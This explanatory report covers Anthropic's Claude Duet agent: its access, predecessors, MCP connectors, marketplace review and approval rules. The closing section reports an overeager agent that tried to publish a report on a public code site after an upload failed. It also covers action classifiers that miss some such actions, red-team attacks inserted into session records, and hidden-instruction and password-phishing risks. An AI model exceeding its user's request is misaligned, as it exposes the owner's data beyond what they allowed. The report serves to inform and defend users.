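# Claude Duet's connectors and small-business tasks

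## What Claude Duet is and who can use it

Claude Duet is a personal AI agent from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. An owner links it to apps the business already uses, such as Gmail, a calendar and QuickBooks, and then messages it much as they would message a colleague. Duet sends a short summary each morning (the morning brief), monitors the linked apps during the day, and carries out tasks ranging from setting up a meeting to building a web app. Anthropic released it on 21 October 2026 as a research preview, an early release to a limited group whose features and limits may change. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) that it built the app for professionals and small business owners who have more to do than they can keep track of.

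An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that takes actions in software over several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers the question it is given. If a chatbot drafts an email, somebody still has to send it. Duet is a proactive agent, which means that it also looks for work and contacts the user without waiting for a request. An owner who uses a chatbot must first remember that something is outstanding, which is often the hard part for a busy owner.

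In the demonstration on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, a café business is 26 days from opening a branch in Chicago. Duet has put together a 41-item opening checklist from the firm's last two openings. It reports that 33 items are done or on track, that it is watching 7, and that one, the health permit, needs the owner's attention today. Duet has already filled in the county's form. The owner approves the $640 fee, and Duet asks the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November. A chatbot could also have explained how to apply for the permit, but only if the owner had thought to ask. The demonstration is advertising, and its business is bigger than a neighborhood café, with venture capital to raise and a $410,000 contract renewal to negotiate, but any small firm could let a permit like this slip.

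According to Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*, Duet checks connected accounts only every few hours because continual checking would use up a subscriber's usage allowance much faster. If a customer writes at ten in the morning about a burst pipe, Duet may not flag the message until the afternoon. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, reports that this early version can also misread a thread or misjudge urgency, gives less weight to personal errands such as booking tickets, and cannot show the user the browser it works in.

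Duet reaches an outside app through a connector, a link that lets Claude read from the app and sometimes act in it. Connectors offer their tools and data to the model through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), an open standard. A skill is a stored set of instructions for doing a repeatable task, such as wording payment reminders the way a particular firm does. A plugin is an installable package of connectors, skills or both. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a plugin the company launched in September 2026 brings a salesperson's Salesforce accounts into Claude and adds 37 ready-made sales skills. Users find connectors and plugins in the Claude Marketplace, Anthropic's catalogue of more than 6,000 of them. For people who already use Claude, Duet picks up the memory, skills and app connections from their existing account.

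### Who can use it

At launch, Anthropic limited Duet to Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, who had to join a waitlist. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) reported that invitations go out in waves. People who get in can use Duet as a separate app on iOS and Android, or in a web browser at claude.ai. Duet costs nothing beyond the subscription during the preview, but its activity, including background checks, counts toward the same usage limits as the rest of Claude. Anthropic has not disclosed what it will charge after the preview, Shao notes.

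Customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans cannot use Duet for now. This is an odd restriction for a product meant for small business owners, because a six-person firm with a Team plan is excluded while a sole trader with a personal Pro subscription can apply. To try Duet, the firm's owner would need a separate individual plan and would be testing it outside any shared setup on the Team account.

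Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier, on 22 September. Anthropic says the model matches the larger Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. Running cost matters more for Duet than for a chatbot because Duet checks a user's apps several times a day, which uses computing power even when the user types nothing.

Little changed in the weeks after launch. On 31 October, Bonifacic (2026) still told readers of *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* that they would first need to join a waitlist. Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November list no changes to Duet's access, price or model.

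Duet's launch terms can be confusing because Anthropic has since renamed its Max plans. Until late October, "Max" covered two tiers, Max 5x at $100 a month and Max 20x at $200. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported on 30 October that Anthropic had renamed the cheaper tier Max and the more expensive one Ultra, without changing their prices or weekly allowances. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* now lists Ultra as a separate plan, but Duet's product page still offers the preview to "Pro and Max". Ultra subscribers were Max subscribers when the waitlist opened, so they presumably remain eligible, but Anthropic has not said so for Duet. It did specify "Pro, Max, and Ultra" for a personal finance feature launched on 5 November. Ultra subscribers may want to check before counting on access to Duet.

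### What Anthropic built it from

Most of the technology in Duet already existed by October. Its closest predecessor is Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released on 12 January 2026, also as a research preview, to Max subscribers with a Mac. Anthropic already had an agent for programmers, Claude Code, and described Cowork as "Claude Code for the rest of your work". *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) described a general-purpose tool that could read, analyse, change and create files on a user's computer. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) noted that Anthropic extended it to Pro subscribers, who paid $20 a month, four days after the launch. Willison, a software developer, had argued for some time that Claude Code was a general agent disguised as a programmer's tool. It could do almost anything on a computer for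 somebody who knew how to use it, but it lacked an interface for everybody else.

Anthropic presented Cowork as a move from conversation to delegation, in which the user sets a task and Cowork plans it and carries it out. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) contrasted this with a common complaint among workers and managers that AI tools produce error-ridden work, which takes more time to correct than it saved. Anthropic answered that Cowork used the same architecture as Claude Code, which engineers would not trust with real products if they constantly had to clean up after it. That answer is reasonable for programming, where people can run the code and find many of the mistakes within minutes. There is no equivalent test for a payment reminder that goes to the wrong customer, and Duet has the same problem because it uses the same technology.

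Cowork at first had two limits that would have made a product like Duet impossible. It ran in an isolated virtual machine on the user's computer, so the computer had to be on, and it worked only when the user gave it something to do. Anthropic loosened the second limit on 25 February with scheduled tasks, which let a user set up a job once and have Cowork repeat it. In March, Anthropic added a persistent thread that Pro and Max subscribers could use to give Cowork tasks from a phone. This was an early version of the single running conversation in Duet.

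The bigger change came on 7 July, when Anthropic began bringing Cowork to the web and mobile phones and running its sessions remotely. Work then continued after the user closed the laptop, and scheduled tasks ran with no device online. In August Anthropic extended Claude's memory across chats and Cowork, and in September it began to merge chat and Cowork so users could ask a quick question or hand over a long task in the same conversation.

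Shao also traces Duet to Claude Tag, a June release that puts Claude into the workplace messaging app Slack, where it can follow discussions and check back on unresolved tasks. Claude Tag is the predecessor that behaves most like Duet. Anthropic sold it only to Team and Enterprise customers, whom it has so far excluded from the Duet preview.

Anthropic had previously marketed a package called Claude for Small Business. It is unclear how much of it went into Duet. The release notes have no separate entry for the package, and neither Shao nor Dotson lists it among Duet's predecessors.

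By October, a Claude subscriber could already have an agent that worked overnight, on a schedule, in connected apps, with a memory of earlier conversations. Duet also decides what to look at and when to interrupt the user. For example, a business owner who wants to keep on top of late payments can schedule a task such as "every Monday, list invoices more than 30 days overdue". If a large customer disputes a bill on a Tuesday, the task does not pick it up, because the owner only asked for overdue invoices. Duet is supposed to find the dispute in the inbox, judge that it matters, and message the owner. Anthropic says the product's value lies in this judgment about what needs the user, what can wait and when to ask first. The weaknesses that Dotson reports would also do the most damage here. An owner can tell that a scheduled task has failed when the expected list is missing, but if Duet wrongly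 decides that a message can wait, the owner hears nothing, just as on a day when nothing needs attention.

Meta and OpenAI released similar products before Anthropic did. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. By 21 October, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and that about a quarter of them used it on a given day. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which also works in the background. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) described both as already popular with consumers. Anthropic has instead marketed Duet for people's work. Shao suggests that the launch may be partly defensive, meant to keep Claude subscribers from using a rival's assistant for their daily tasks.

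### The tasks named at launch

Anthropic's announcement lists one simple administrative task, scheduling meetings, and several more complex ones: building dashboards, creating financial or sales forecasts, prototyping, and building web apps. Dotson reports that Duet returns finished work as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck for the user to review. The complex tasks may stand out more to an owner with no technical staff, who would otherwise have to pay an outsider to build a dashboard or web app, or do without one.

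Shao describes the idea behind Claude Duet as an assistant that checks connected accounts for things like unpaid invoices and drafts the reminders without waiting for a prompt. Shao also reports that Anthropic's intended customers include people who manage invoices, payroll and customer follow-ups, which is not a claim that Duet can run payroll.

Descriptions of Duet also suggest that it can catch messages the owner has overlooked. Anthropic's product page describes it as an agent that handles the user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups, and Shao writes that it can check email, draft replies and follow up on unfinished work. Catching missed messages would also fit the promise to get in touch when something needs attention.

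The café demonstration covers much more than the announcement's list. Besides dealing with the permit, Duet drafts refunds for a weekend's 27 wrong delivery orders, summarises a customer's requested contract changes, prepares invitations for three job finalists, and rebuilds a slide deck for investors. Each task depends on the right apps being connected and their records being in order, and the demonstration starts with both in place.

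Dotson names two people who had used Duet by launch day. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, talks through his to-do list with it on walks. Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses it to schedule user interviews and ship code. Both work for the company that sells Duet, and apart from the scheduling, these tasks don't resemble the work of a café owner or an electrician.

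## Connecting business apps through the Claude Marketplace

Duet can report only on the apps that a business has connected. If an electrician gets customer emails in Gmail and keeps bills in QuickBooks, connecting only Gmail lets Duet find a customer's complaint but not the $900 that customer owes. Connecting an app is usually quick, but the owner makes some lasting choices, such as which login to use and how much access to allow.

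### One connection from start to finish

An owner who uses Intuit's accounting software, QuickBooks, for example, can search the catalogue and find an entry named Intuit QuickBooks Labs. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* labels it a beta and says it can categorise bank transactions, reconcile accounts, send invoices and run reports. A link beside the entry adds it to Claude, but the owner then has to sign in to QuickBooks. Connecting it therefore takes more than the "single click" promised in *Discover tools that work with Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of its first connector directory.

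Anthropic's policy for listed software requires remote connectors that need a login to use OAuth 2.0, the method behind most "Sign in with Google" buttons. The owner types the QuickBooks password on Intuit's page, and Intuit issues a token, a long string of characters that stands for the owner's permission. (Duet never directly sees the password or the token, according to Anthropic.)

Before issuing the token, Intuit asks the owner to approve what the connection may do. Approval screens often cover a whole category, such as all accounting data, so an owner may not be able to allow access to reports but not invoices. The choice of login can matter more, because a connection can normally do no more than the account used to sign in. For example, according to Anthropic's summary, the connector for Atlassian, a maker of project software, works with the user's existing permissions. An owner who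 signs in as the company's administrator therefore grants the widest access available. If the app allows restricted users, a login with access to invoices but not payroll is safer.

The QuickBooks connector links Claude to an MCP server, a program that the app's maker or another developer runs. To find out what it can do with QuickBooks, Claude requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. Claude chooses a tool largely by its description, so Anthropic's policy requires descriptions to be narrow, unambiguous and an exact match for what the tool does. Developers must also label tools that only read data with `readOnlyHint` and tools that can destroy it with `destructiveHint`, but they could get these labels wrong.

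Suppose the owner then asks Duet who has owed the business money for more than a month. The model picks a tool, fills in its inputs and sends a call. The simplified example below uses an invented tool and invented figures.

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_overdue_invoices",
    "arguments": {
      "as_of": "2026-11-30",
      "min_days_overdue": 30
    }
  }
}
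```

The server looks up the records and returns something like this:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "invoices": [
      {
        "number": "1042",
        "customer": "Harlow Dental",
        "total": 1850.00,
        "balance": 1850.00,
        "days_overdue": 46
      },
      {
        "number": "1057",
        "customer": "Pine Street Bakery",
        "total": 840.00,
        "balance": 420.00,
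        "days_overdue": 33
      }
    ],
    "has_more": true
  }
}
```

Claude reads the result and writes the owner a message, which could be wrong even if every figure above is correct. The bakery has paid half its bill, so the two customers owe $2,270, but a careless answer would add up the totals and report $2,690. The last line, which is easier to miss, means that the server has more overdue invoices to send and Claude has to make a second call to get them. Without that call, the owner sees only two debtors when there may be nine.

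The owner can check Duet's report against QuickBooks' own report of unpaid invoices by age, comparing the number of invoices and the amount outstanding. This takes a minute or two if the owner asks Duet to include invoice numbers. It is worth doing for the first few reports and whenever a figure looks surprisingly good.

A connection can also stop working, such as when the sign-in expires or someone changes the password. Under Anthropic's policy, developers should return a helpful error to Claude when a call fails, but the owner may not hear about it and could mistake a broken connection for a lack of activity. An owner who has heard nothing about invoices for a while can ask Duet for the newest invoice in QuickBooks and check whether it is current.

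### What "more than 6,000" counts

Anthropic advertises that Duet works with "more than 6,000 connectors and plugins" but doesn't explain what the figure includes. At the start of November, the company's own catalogue listed only 1,578 entries, made up of 1,050 connectors and 528 plugins.

*Claudeを「置き場」にしてしまう発想* (claudenewsjp, 2026) cites a third figure, from a late-September headline on the technology news site BleepingComputer about "2,000+ plugins and connectors". Growth could explain a rise from 2,000 to 6,000 in a month, particularly as Anthropic had just made it easier for developers to submit plugins, but it cannot explain why the catalogue held fewer than 1,600 entries after the company had begun to advertise 6,000. The larger figure probably includes things that the main catalogue leaves out. It may include a separate collection of community plugins on GitHub, a site where programmers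 share code. Four Signals' *[GitHub Trending] anthropics/claude-plugins-community* (2026) described this collection in August as an official marketplace, but nothing confirms that Anthropic counts it.

The total means little to a small business. The top six plugins on Anthropic's list are all for programmers, for tasks such as reviewing code and testing websites. Recent connectors include a J.P. Morgan tool for planning changes to investment portfolios and an assistant for military families. In *Claude's marketplace push feels more practical than flashy*, claudenews (2026) remarked that a number like the September figure "can hide a lot of dead weight". A florist, for example, will do better to search for the five or six apps the shop already pays for.

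The name "Claude Marketplace" causes some confusion because in March 2026 it referred to a purchasing scheme for large customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the scheme was open only to applications powered by Claude, meaning finished software from other companies. Drecksler writes in *Anthropic is launching a marketplace for AI software* that Anthropic did not plan to take a cut of the sales, and that customers with annual spending commitments to Anthropic could put part of that money toward these products.

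The scheme continues as part of a bigger site, Anthropic's *Claude Marketplace*, which has one area for adding connectors and plugins, another for buying Claude-powered products such as the programming tool Cursor, and a third for finding consultants. Only the first is relevant to most Duet users. Someone on a monthly Pro subscription has no annual commitment to spend, and adding the Gmail connector is not the same as buying software through Anthropic. A connector does not include the app, so the business still needs its own QuickBooks or Shopify account.

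### What each connector can read and change

Some of a connector's tools only read data, and others write, meaning they create, change, send or delete something. The owner has a chance to spot the bad answer when Claude misreads an invoice, but a wrong invoice that Claude sends has already reached a customer. The table shows what Anthropic has published about the main business apps. Most of this comes from one-line summaries in the catalogue, so a connector may well have tools that the table doesn't list.

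| App | What Claude can read | What Claude can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Searches the inbox and summarises threads | Drafts replies |
| Google Calendar | The user's schedule | Manages the schedule and coordinates meetings |
| Slack | Slack data, including conversations | Sends messages and creates canvases, which are shared documents |
| Microsoft 365 | Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint | With write tools on: email, calendar events, mailbox settings, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint; nothing in Teams |
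| QuickBooks (beta) | Runs reports | Categorises transactions, reconciles accounts and sends invoices |
| Stripe (card payments) | Customer and payment data | Not specified |
| Shopify (online shops) | Analyses the store | Builds and manages the store |
| HubSpot (customer records) | Customer and sales records | "Action", with no detail |
| Canva (design) | Searches designs | Creates, fills in and exports designs |
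| Notion (notes and databases) | Searches the workspace | Updates the workspace |
| Gusto (payroll) | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ramp (company cards and bills) | Not specified | Not specified |
| DocuSign (signatures) | Not specified | Not specified |

Duet's product page shows the Gusto, Ramp and DocuSign logos without explaining what their connectors do. The DocuSign connector, for example, could let Claude send a contract for signature, or only check whether a customer has signed. An owner should read a connector's listing and tool descriptions before using Duet with any of these apps.

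Until 7 July 2026, the Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read. Anthropic then added write tools that let Claude write, send and sort email, edit the calendar, change mailbox settings, and create or edit files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging app, stayed read-only.

If a restaurant's kitchen staff report a broken fridge in Teams, Duet could find the message, email a repair firm from Outlook and put the visit in the calendar, but it could not use this connector to tell the kitchen that somebody is coming. The Slack connector could send that message. An owner who assumes that Duet can do the same things in every connected Microsoft app may never post the reply, and the staff may call a second repair firm. The catalogue's one-line summary lists access to "SharePoint, OneDrive, Outlook, and Teams" without mentioning that Duet can do less in Teams.

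Before Duet can use the write tools, an administrator of Microsoft Entra, the system that manages a firm's Microsoft accounts, must also consent to the wider permissions, and an administrator must then enable the tools for the organisation. In a small firm, the Entra administrator may be the owner, or a contractor who set up the email years ago and is no longer in touch. If Duet can find messages in Outlook but cannot draft a reply, missing consent is a likely cause. Anthropic wrote these instructions for organisations, and it is unclear how a Duet user on an individual plan would enable the tools.

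Google's apps have changed as well. The Google Drive summary covers searching, reading and uploading files, but *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026) announced further connectors on 6 October, in beta, for working on Google files directly from Claude. Users who connected Drive last spring and found that Claude could not edit a spreadsheet may be out of date. The Gmail summary mentions drafts but not sending, yet Duet offers to send an email in Anthropic's café demonstration. The demonstration doesn't identify the email service, so Gmail users may want to test sending with a message to their own address.

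Anthropic's policy excludes software that transfers money or carries out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic has given written permission. Connecting Gusto therefore may not let Duet run payroll, and connecting Ramp may not let it pay a bill. In the demonstration, the owner approves the permit fee in Link, a separate payment service.

The restriction does not stop a connector from costing money in other ways. Adspirer Social Ads, a trending entry in November, plans and runs advertising campaigns on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to its summary, it launches campaigns in a paused state, but once somebody switches a campaign on, that campaign spends the owner's budget every day. Before adding a connector with write tools, owners may want to work out the most expensive mistake it could cause.

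### How Anthropic reviews a listing

Outside developers write most of the contents of a catalogue like this, so it matters a good deal how carefully Anthropic checks their work. The company opened a developer portal for submissions on 25 September 2026. Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic abre el portal de plugins para Claude*, explains that developers need a paid Claude plan and can submit either a connector, which points to a server they run, or a plugin whose files are on GitHub.

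Under Anthropic's instructions for plugins, the developer first runs a validation check, which finds problems in the plugin's files and listing. The developer then answers questions about data, such as whether the plugin handles personal information, how long it keeps what it collects, and whether it sends any of that data to services beyond the declared connectors. The developer must also say whether the plugin is for under-18s. After submission, the portal validates the plugin again and runs a security scan, which can report problems such as sending data to an undisclosed destination.

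A version that fails the automated checks cannot go live, and certain findings hold a version until an Anthropic reviewer has read and cleared it. By default, a reviewer publishes even the versions that pass every check. But Anthropic can relax that default so that a reviewer handles only the first version, and later versions go live automatically if they pass the checks. A plugin that a reviewer approved in October may therefore be running code in December that no reviewer has read. However, if a new version fails the security scan, users keep getting the last published version, and all later versions wait until a reviewer clears the plugin.

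This process should catch careless developers and some dishonest ones. Anthropic describes a "basic automated review" for community plugins and an "Anthropic Verified" badge for plugins it has checked further for quality and safety. It acknowledges that its review has limits and advises people to install plugins only from developers they trust.

A connector's server is harder to check than a plugin's files. The scan covers the files the developer submitted, but the server runs on the developer's own machines, and the developer can change it without submitting anything new. Anthropic relies on its policy and on what it calls ongoing reviews. The policy forbids hidden instructions, which could lead an agent to do things its user never asked for. It also bars software from collecting more of a conversation than it needs, or from extracting Claude's memory and chat history. A developer who breaks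 these rules can lose the listing, but only after someone notices. Removing a plugin from the catalogue does not always remove it from users' accounts. Users who installed it stop getting updates, and their copy "may be removed".

A listing also doesn't mean that a connector gives correct answers for a particular business. Developers have to supply a test account with sample data and at least three working examples, which shows that the main functions work on clean records but not how the connector handles ten years of duplicate customers and partially matched payments.

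The safest choice for a main business app is usually the connector from the company that makes the app. Intuit already holds a firm's QuickBooks data, so using Intuit's connector shares that data with one new company, Anthropic. A reporting plugin from an unknown developer may share it with another company as well. If an owner wants such a plugin, the listing should have a privacy policy and a working support contact, because Anthropic requires both from any developer whose software collects user data. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can also turn on their own scan of third-party skills and plugins, but Duet is not available on that plan.

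### When there is no connector

Many websites that small businesses depend on have no connector. A county permit office or a local wholesaler with an outdated order form is unlikely to build one. Duet can use these sites through its cloud browser, which runs on Anthropic's servers and lets Duet read pages, click buttons and type into forms.

With a connector, Claude needed one call, or perhaps two, for the overdue invoices in the earlier example. In a browser, it would have to open QuickBooks, get past the sign-in page, find the right menu, set a filter, read the table and move to the next page. It would have to look at the screen and decide what to do at each step, so the work would take longer and tend to use more of the subscriber's allowance.

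The browser can also fail in more ways. A redesigned page can move the button, and a site may text a security code to a phone that Duet cannot read. Data on a web page is also harder to interpret. The connector returned a field named "balance", but on a web page the model has to work out which column holds the amount still owing. Connectors are almost certainly faster and more reliable than the browser, but no one appears to have published speeds or error rates for either in Duet, so the size of the difference is unknown.

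Through a browser, Duet can in principle do whatever a person can do on the page, including tasks that a connector doesn't support. A connector can do only what its developer built a tool for. If the QuickBooks connector had no tool for changing a due date, for example, Duet could not change one through the connector, however simple the job is on the website.

According to Dotson, users cannot see the browser Duet works in, which makes Duet's results harder to check. After Duet submits a form, the owner should look for evidence outside Duet, such as a confirmation email or an entry in the site's order history. Duet's statement that it submitted the form is weaker evidence, because the model may have misread an error page. For an important one-off job, the owner could instead use Claude in Chrome, an extension that works in the user's own browser and that Anthropic has offered to all paying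 subscribers since December 2025.

### The November additions

Anthropic announced two sets of changes to connectors in November 2026, but neither clearly applies to Duet. *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced an upgrade to interactive connectors on 10 November. These connectors display part of an outside app inside the conversation, where the user can work with it directly. *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (Anthropic) describes a Slack version that lets a user format a message and review it before posting. The feature depends on MCP Apps, an extension to MCP that lets a server supply buttons and forms as well as data.

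These displays have worked in Claude's regular mobile app since March. Duet is a separate app, so it may not show them. They would be useful in Duet, because users can catch mistakes more easily when they see a message as the recipient will.

The second set came on 24 November. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), a server can now publish skills along with its tools. A tool's description covers what the tool does, but not how to combine several tools in a longer job. Shopify uses the feature to guide Claude through designing and updating a merchant's whole online store, and HubSpot uses it to help new customers get set up. Claude loads a skill only when it needs one, and the user doesn't have to install anything.

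Anthropic announced three other additions for longer or more interactive work. Tasks lets a server keep working on a long job while Claude does something else. Elicitation lets a server ask the user for missing information partway through a job, such as which of two companies a report should cover. Both are generally available. The third, File Uploads, is for passing files to a server and was still to come.

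The first of these features, Skills over MCP, is the one Duet is most likely to support. It is a public beta, on by default for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers. Duet's users come from those plans and their connectors carry over, so a Shopify merchant may find that Duet already has Shopify's instructions. But Anthropic lists Claude and Claude Code as the places where the beta works, and does not list Duet.

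A drawback of the feature, wherever it works, is that the instructions Claude follows for a shop can change without the shopkeeper doing anything, because the skills update whenever the developer updates the server. This is convenient when Shopify fixes a mistake, but it is one more reason to prefer connectors from companies the business already trusts.

### Apps that carry over, and disconnecting them

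Carrying over connected apps from an existing Claude account saves time, but Duet uses those permissions differently from ordinary chat. Someone may have connected Gmail last year to summarise one long thread and then forgotten about it. In chat, Claude used the connection only when they asked a question, but Duet's agent checks the inbox every few hours and may propose replies. It makes sense to review the list of connected apps before sending Duet a first message, and to remove any that the business would not connect today.

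Disconnecting an app stops Claude from making new calls to it. If an owner disconnects an email app, for example, Duet can no longer read the inbox or draft messages in it. Any repeated task that needs the disconnected app will fail or come back incomplete. Removing the app from the user's Claude account should also remove it from Duet, but an owner who urgently needs it disconnected should check by asking Duet for something only that app could supply.

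Many services, including Google and Intuit, also let customers see which outside apps can access their accounts. Cancelling Claude's access there makes the token useless, whatever Claude's own settings show. This is the more dependable method after a lost phone or a dispute with a former employee.

Disconnecting an app does not undo the work Duet has already done with it. An invoice Duet sent last week is still with the customer, and a spreadsheet it built from QuickBooks still holds the old figures. Names and amounts Duet mentioned in its messages remain in the conversation, and a separate setting controls what Claude keeps in its memory.

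### Which apps to connect first

A workable rule is to start with the app where the business last lost money or a customer because nobody noticed something. The owner can then have Duet only read from that app until its reports have matched the app's own screens for about two weeks. In Microsoft 365, the owner can do this by leaving the write tools off. In other apps, the owner may have to reject any changes Duet proposes.

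A plumber or hairdresser will usually connect email first, then the calendar, because an agent needs to see the calendar to handle a request to move an appointment. Accounting software can come next, ideally through a login with restricted access. Payroll can wait because it changes only once or twice a month and contains the staff's most private details, and because Anthropic has published little about what Duet can do with it.

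Connecting every app on the first day has two drawbacks. Duet's background checks will probably use more of the subscriber's allowance as the number of apps grows. Mistakes also become harder to trace. If the morning brief contains a wrong amount and only Gmail and QuickBooks are connected, the owner can find the source in a few minutes. With fifteen apps connected, the owner may stop trusting the brief instead of looking for the source.

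## Deciding what Duet may do without asking

Once an owner connects a mailbox and an accounting app, Duet is able to email every customer of the business. Anthropic sets the rules on which actions Duet takes alone, which need the owner's approval and which it refuses. On launch day the company published only a short outline of those rules. *Anthropic Says Claude Duet Waits for Your Approval* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an AI-written audit, found that Duet does not appear in the technical documents behind the outline. Anthropic later published a longer safety article, which Pogorelec summarised on 26 October in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026).

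### Four groups of actions

| What Duet does | Which actions | Business example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | Reads connected apps, prepares briefings, writes drafts, and sends messages that it does not consider potentially sensitive | Finds a question about opening hours and drafts the reply |
| Asks first | Sends potentially sensitive messages, signs documents, deletes things | Deletes 40 duplicate customers from a contact list |
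| Asks every time | Makes payments, creates accounts | Buys $85 of packaging, or opens a trade account with a new wholesaler |
| Refuses, even with approval | Uses someone else's account, trades securities, moves money between bank accounts | Moves this month's sales tax from checking to savings |

Duet needs a new approval for each "asks every time" action. An owner who approved a packaging purchase last week gets another request this week, and Anthropic offers no "don't ask again" option for payments, new accounts or deleted orders. If a message includes private information, however, the owner's original instruction can count as consent.

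The same rules apply to Duet's background work. If an overnight routine finds that the shop's web address is about to expire, Duet can tell the owner, but it can't pay for the renewal until somebody approves it.

The list of tasks Duet refuses includes some everyday jobs. Many owners move each month's sales tax into a savings account so that they don't spend it, and they will have to keep doing that themselves. The ban on using someone else's account may also affect firms where several people share one login. Duet might refuse if an employee asks it to order stock through the manager's wholesale account, though it is unclear how Duet would know whose account it is.

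Websites can also refuse Duet. Its browser identifies itself as an agent to the sites it visits, and before launch Anthropic contacted some large sites so that they could refuse it.

### Which messages need approval

Sources differ on whether Duet asks before sending every message. Anthropic's announcement says Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf", which seems to cover every message. EconoTimes wrote that Duet needs approval before "certain actions". The safety article, the most specific of the three, says Duet asks before sending *potentially sensitive* messages, so Duet can send some emails before the owner has seen them.

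It is hard to predict from that phrase where Duet will draw the line. Duet can presumably send a reply giving the shop's opening hours without asking, but not one about a customer's debt. Most of a small firm's email, such as quotes, apologies for late deliveries and promises to come on Thursday, falls in between. If "sensitive" mainly means private, Duet could send commercially risky messages without asking. A roofer's quote may contain no private information, but the roofer would want to see it before it went out if Duet had typed $4,000 instead of $14,000.

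### One email through the checks

Suppose a massage therapist tells Duet that Maria Lopez's employer pays for her sessions and asks it to send the employer a receipt for October. Duet looks up the four appointments and payments, finds the employer's address in an old email thread, and drafts a short message with the receipt attached. The draft also mentions a lower back injury, because the calendar entries mention it.

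An action classifier, a model separate from the one that wrote the email, then decides whether to allow or block what Duet proposes to do. It checks whether the action matches what the user wanted. The therapist asked Duet to send the employer a receipt, so the classifier should allow this email. If Duet instead tried to send receipts to every client's employer, the classifier should block it.

A second classifier checks the message for sensitive information. The injury is a health detail, and the therapist never asked Duet to mention it, so this check should stop the email. Duet can take the sentence out and submit a new version.

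The therapist may now see an approval card, which shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including all the recipients. The card is outside the model, so text in an email that Duet reads can't trigger a response to it on her behalf. If she approves, Duet sends the receipt. Pogorelec describes each of these checks but not their exact order, and Duet might send a plain receipt with no private details without showing a card.

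The card is most useful for mistakes that software can't detect. If Maria changed jobs in September, for example, the address belongs to her old employer. The therapist might know this, but neither classifier could detect it.

The action classifier also lets through some actions it should stop. Its published error rates come from Claude Code, which Anthropic says uses the same classifier as Duet. According to The Stochastic Parrot, an Anthropic engineering post reports that the classifier failed to stop 17% of real overeager actions, in which the agent did more than its user had asked.

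Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic saw some of the attacks and strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

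In one of Anthropic's examples of an overeager action, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked it. In a small firm, an agent might similarly put a price list on a public web page because the file is too large to email. If the classifier misses an action like that and Duet doesn't show a card for it, nobody reviews it before the price list is public and competitors can find it.

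### What Duet will not share

Anthropic sorts sensitive information into two tiers. The stricter tier covers passwords and other credentials, full payment card and bank account numbers, and government identification numbers. Duet has instructions never to share these, even if its user asks. The second tier covers other private information, including health and financial details, which Duet may share only with explicit consent.

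The first tier will sometimes inconvenience an owner. American businesses routinely ask the freelancers they pay for a W-9 tax form, and a sole proprietor's W-9 often carries a Social Security number. Duet should refuse to send that form, or to email a new customer the full account number for a bank transfer. The owner has to send both personally, which takes a minute and is probably a good habit.

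The user can give consent for the second tier in the instruction itself. If the therapist had written "send the receipt and say what the treatment was for", that could count. But the therapist would be the one consenting. Maria may not want her employer to know about her back, and Duet can't ask her. A business that holds other people's health or financial records still has to work out for itself what it may pass on.

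The check covers files that Duet uploads through its browser as well as messages. Anthropic says that during the preview the check may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages. If Duet removes a harmless sentence from an email, the cause is probably a false alarm. A miss is harder to notice because the message goes out as usual.

### Passwords and sign-in tokens

Duet can sign in to a website without the model receiving the password. The owner types the password into a form in the Claude app. The form encrypts it with a one-time key that exists only on the machine running the cloud browser, then sends the encrypted password directly to that machine for the browser to enter on the site. The model can operate the browser only through a fixed set of commands, and it gets back the page's text and any downloaded files. Cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in, stay on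 the browser's machine.

Connected apps use a similar arrangement. The model works with a placeholder instead of the sign-in token, and a separate service inserts the real token as each request goes out. Anthropic says passwords, cookies and tokens never enter Duet's memory either.

Someone who tricks the model cannot get a password from it, because it has none. The model could still misuse an account that is already open, for example by sending a damaging email from a connected mailbox, so keeping credentials away from it does not replace the checks on its actions.

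Anthropic warns that attackers could imitate the password form. A genuine request appears only in the Claude app or on Claude's website, during a sign-in the user started. An email saying that Duet needs the QuickBooks password again is therefore fraudulent, even if it looks convincing. If a form appears unexpectedly in the app, the owner can close it and start the sign-in again.

Support for 1Password, a password manager, was planned but not yet available in late October. It will let users approve a request for a login without passing the details through the model. Until it arrives, owners who use 1Password can copy the password into Duet's form.

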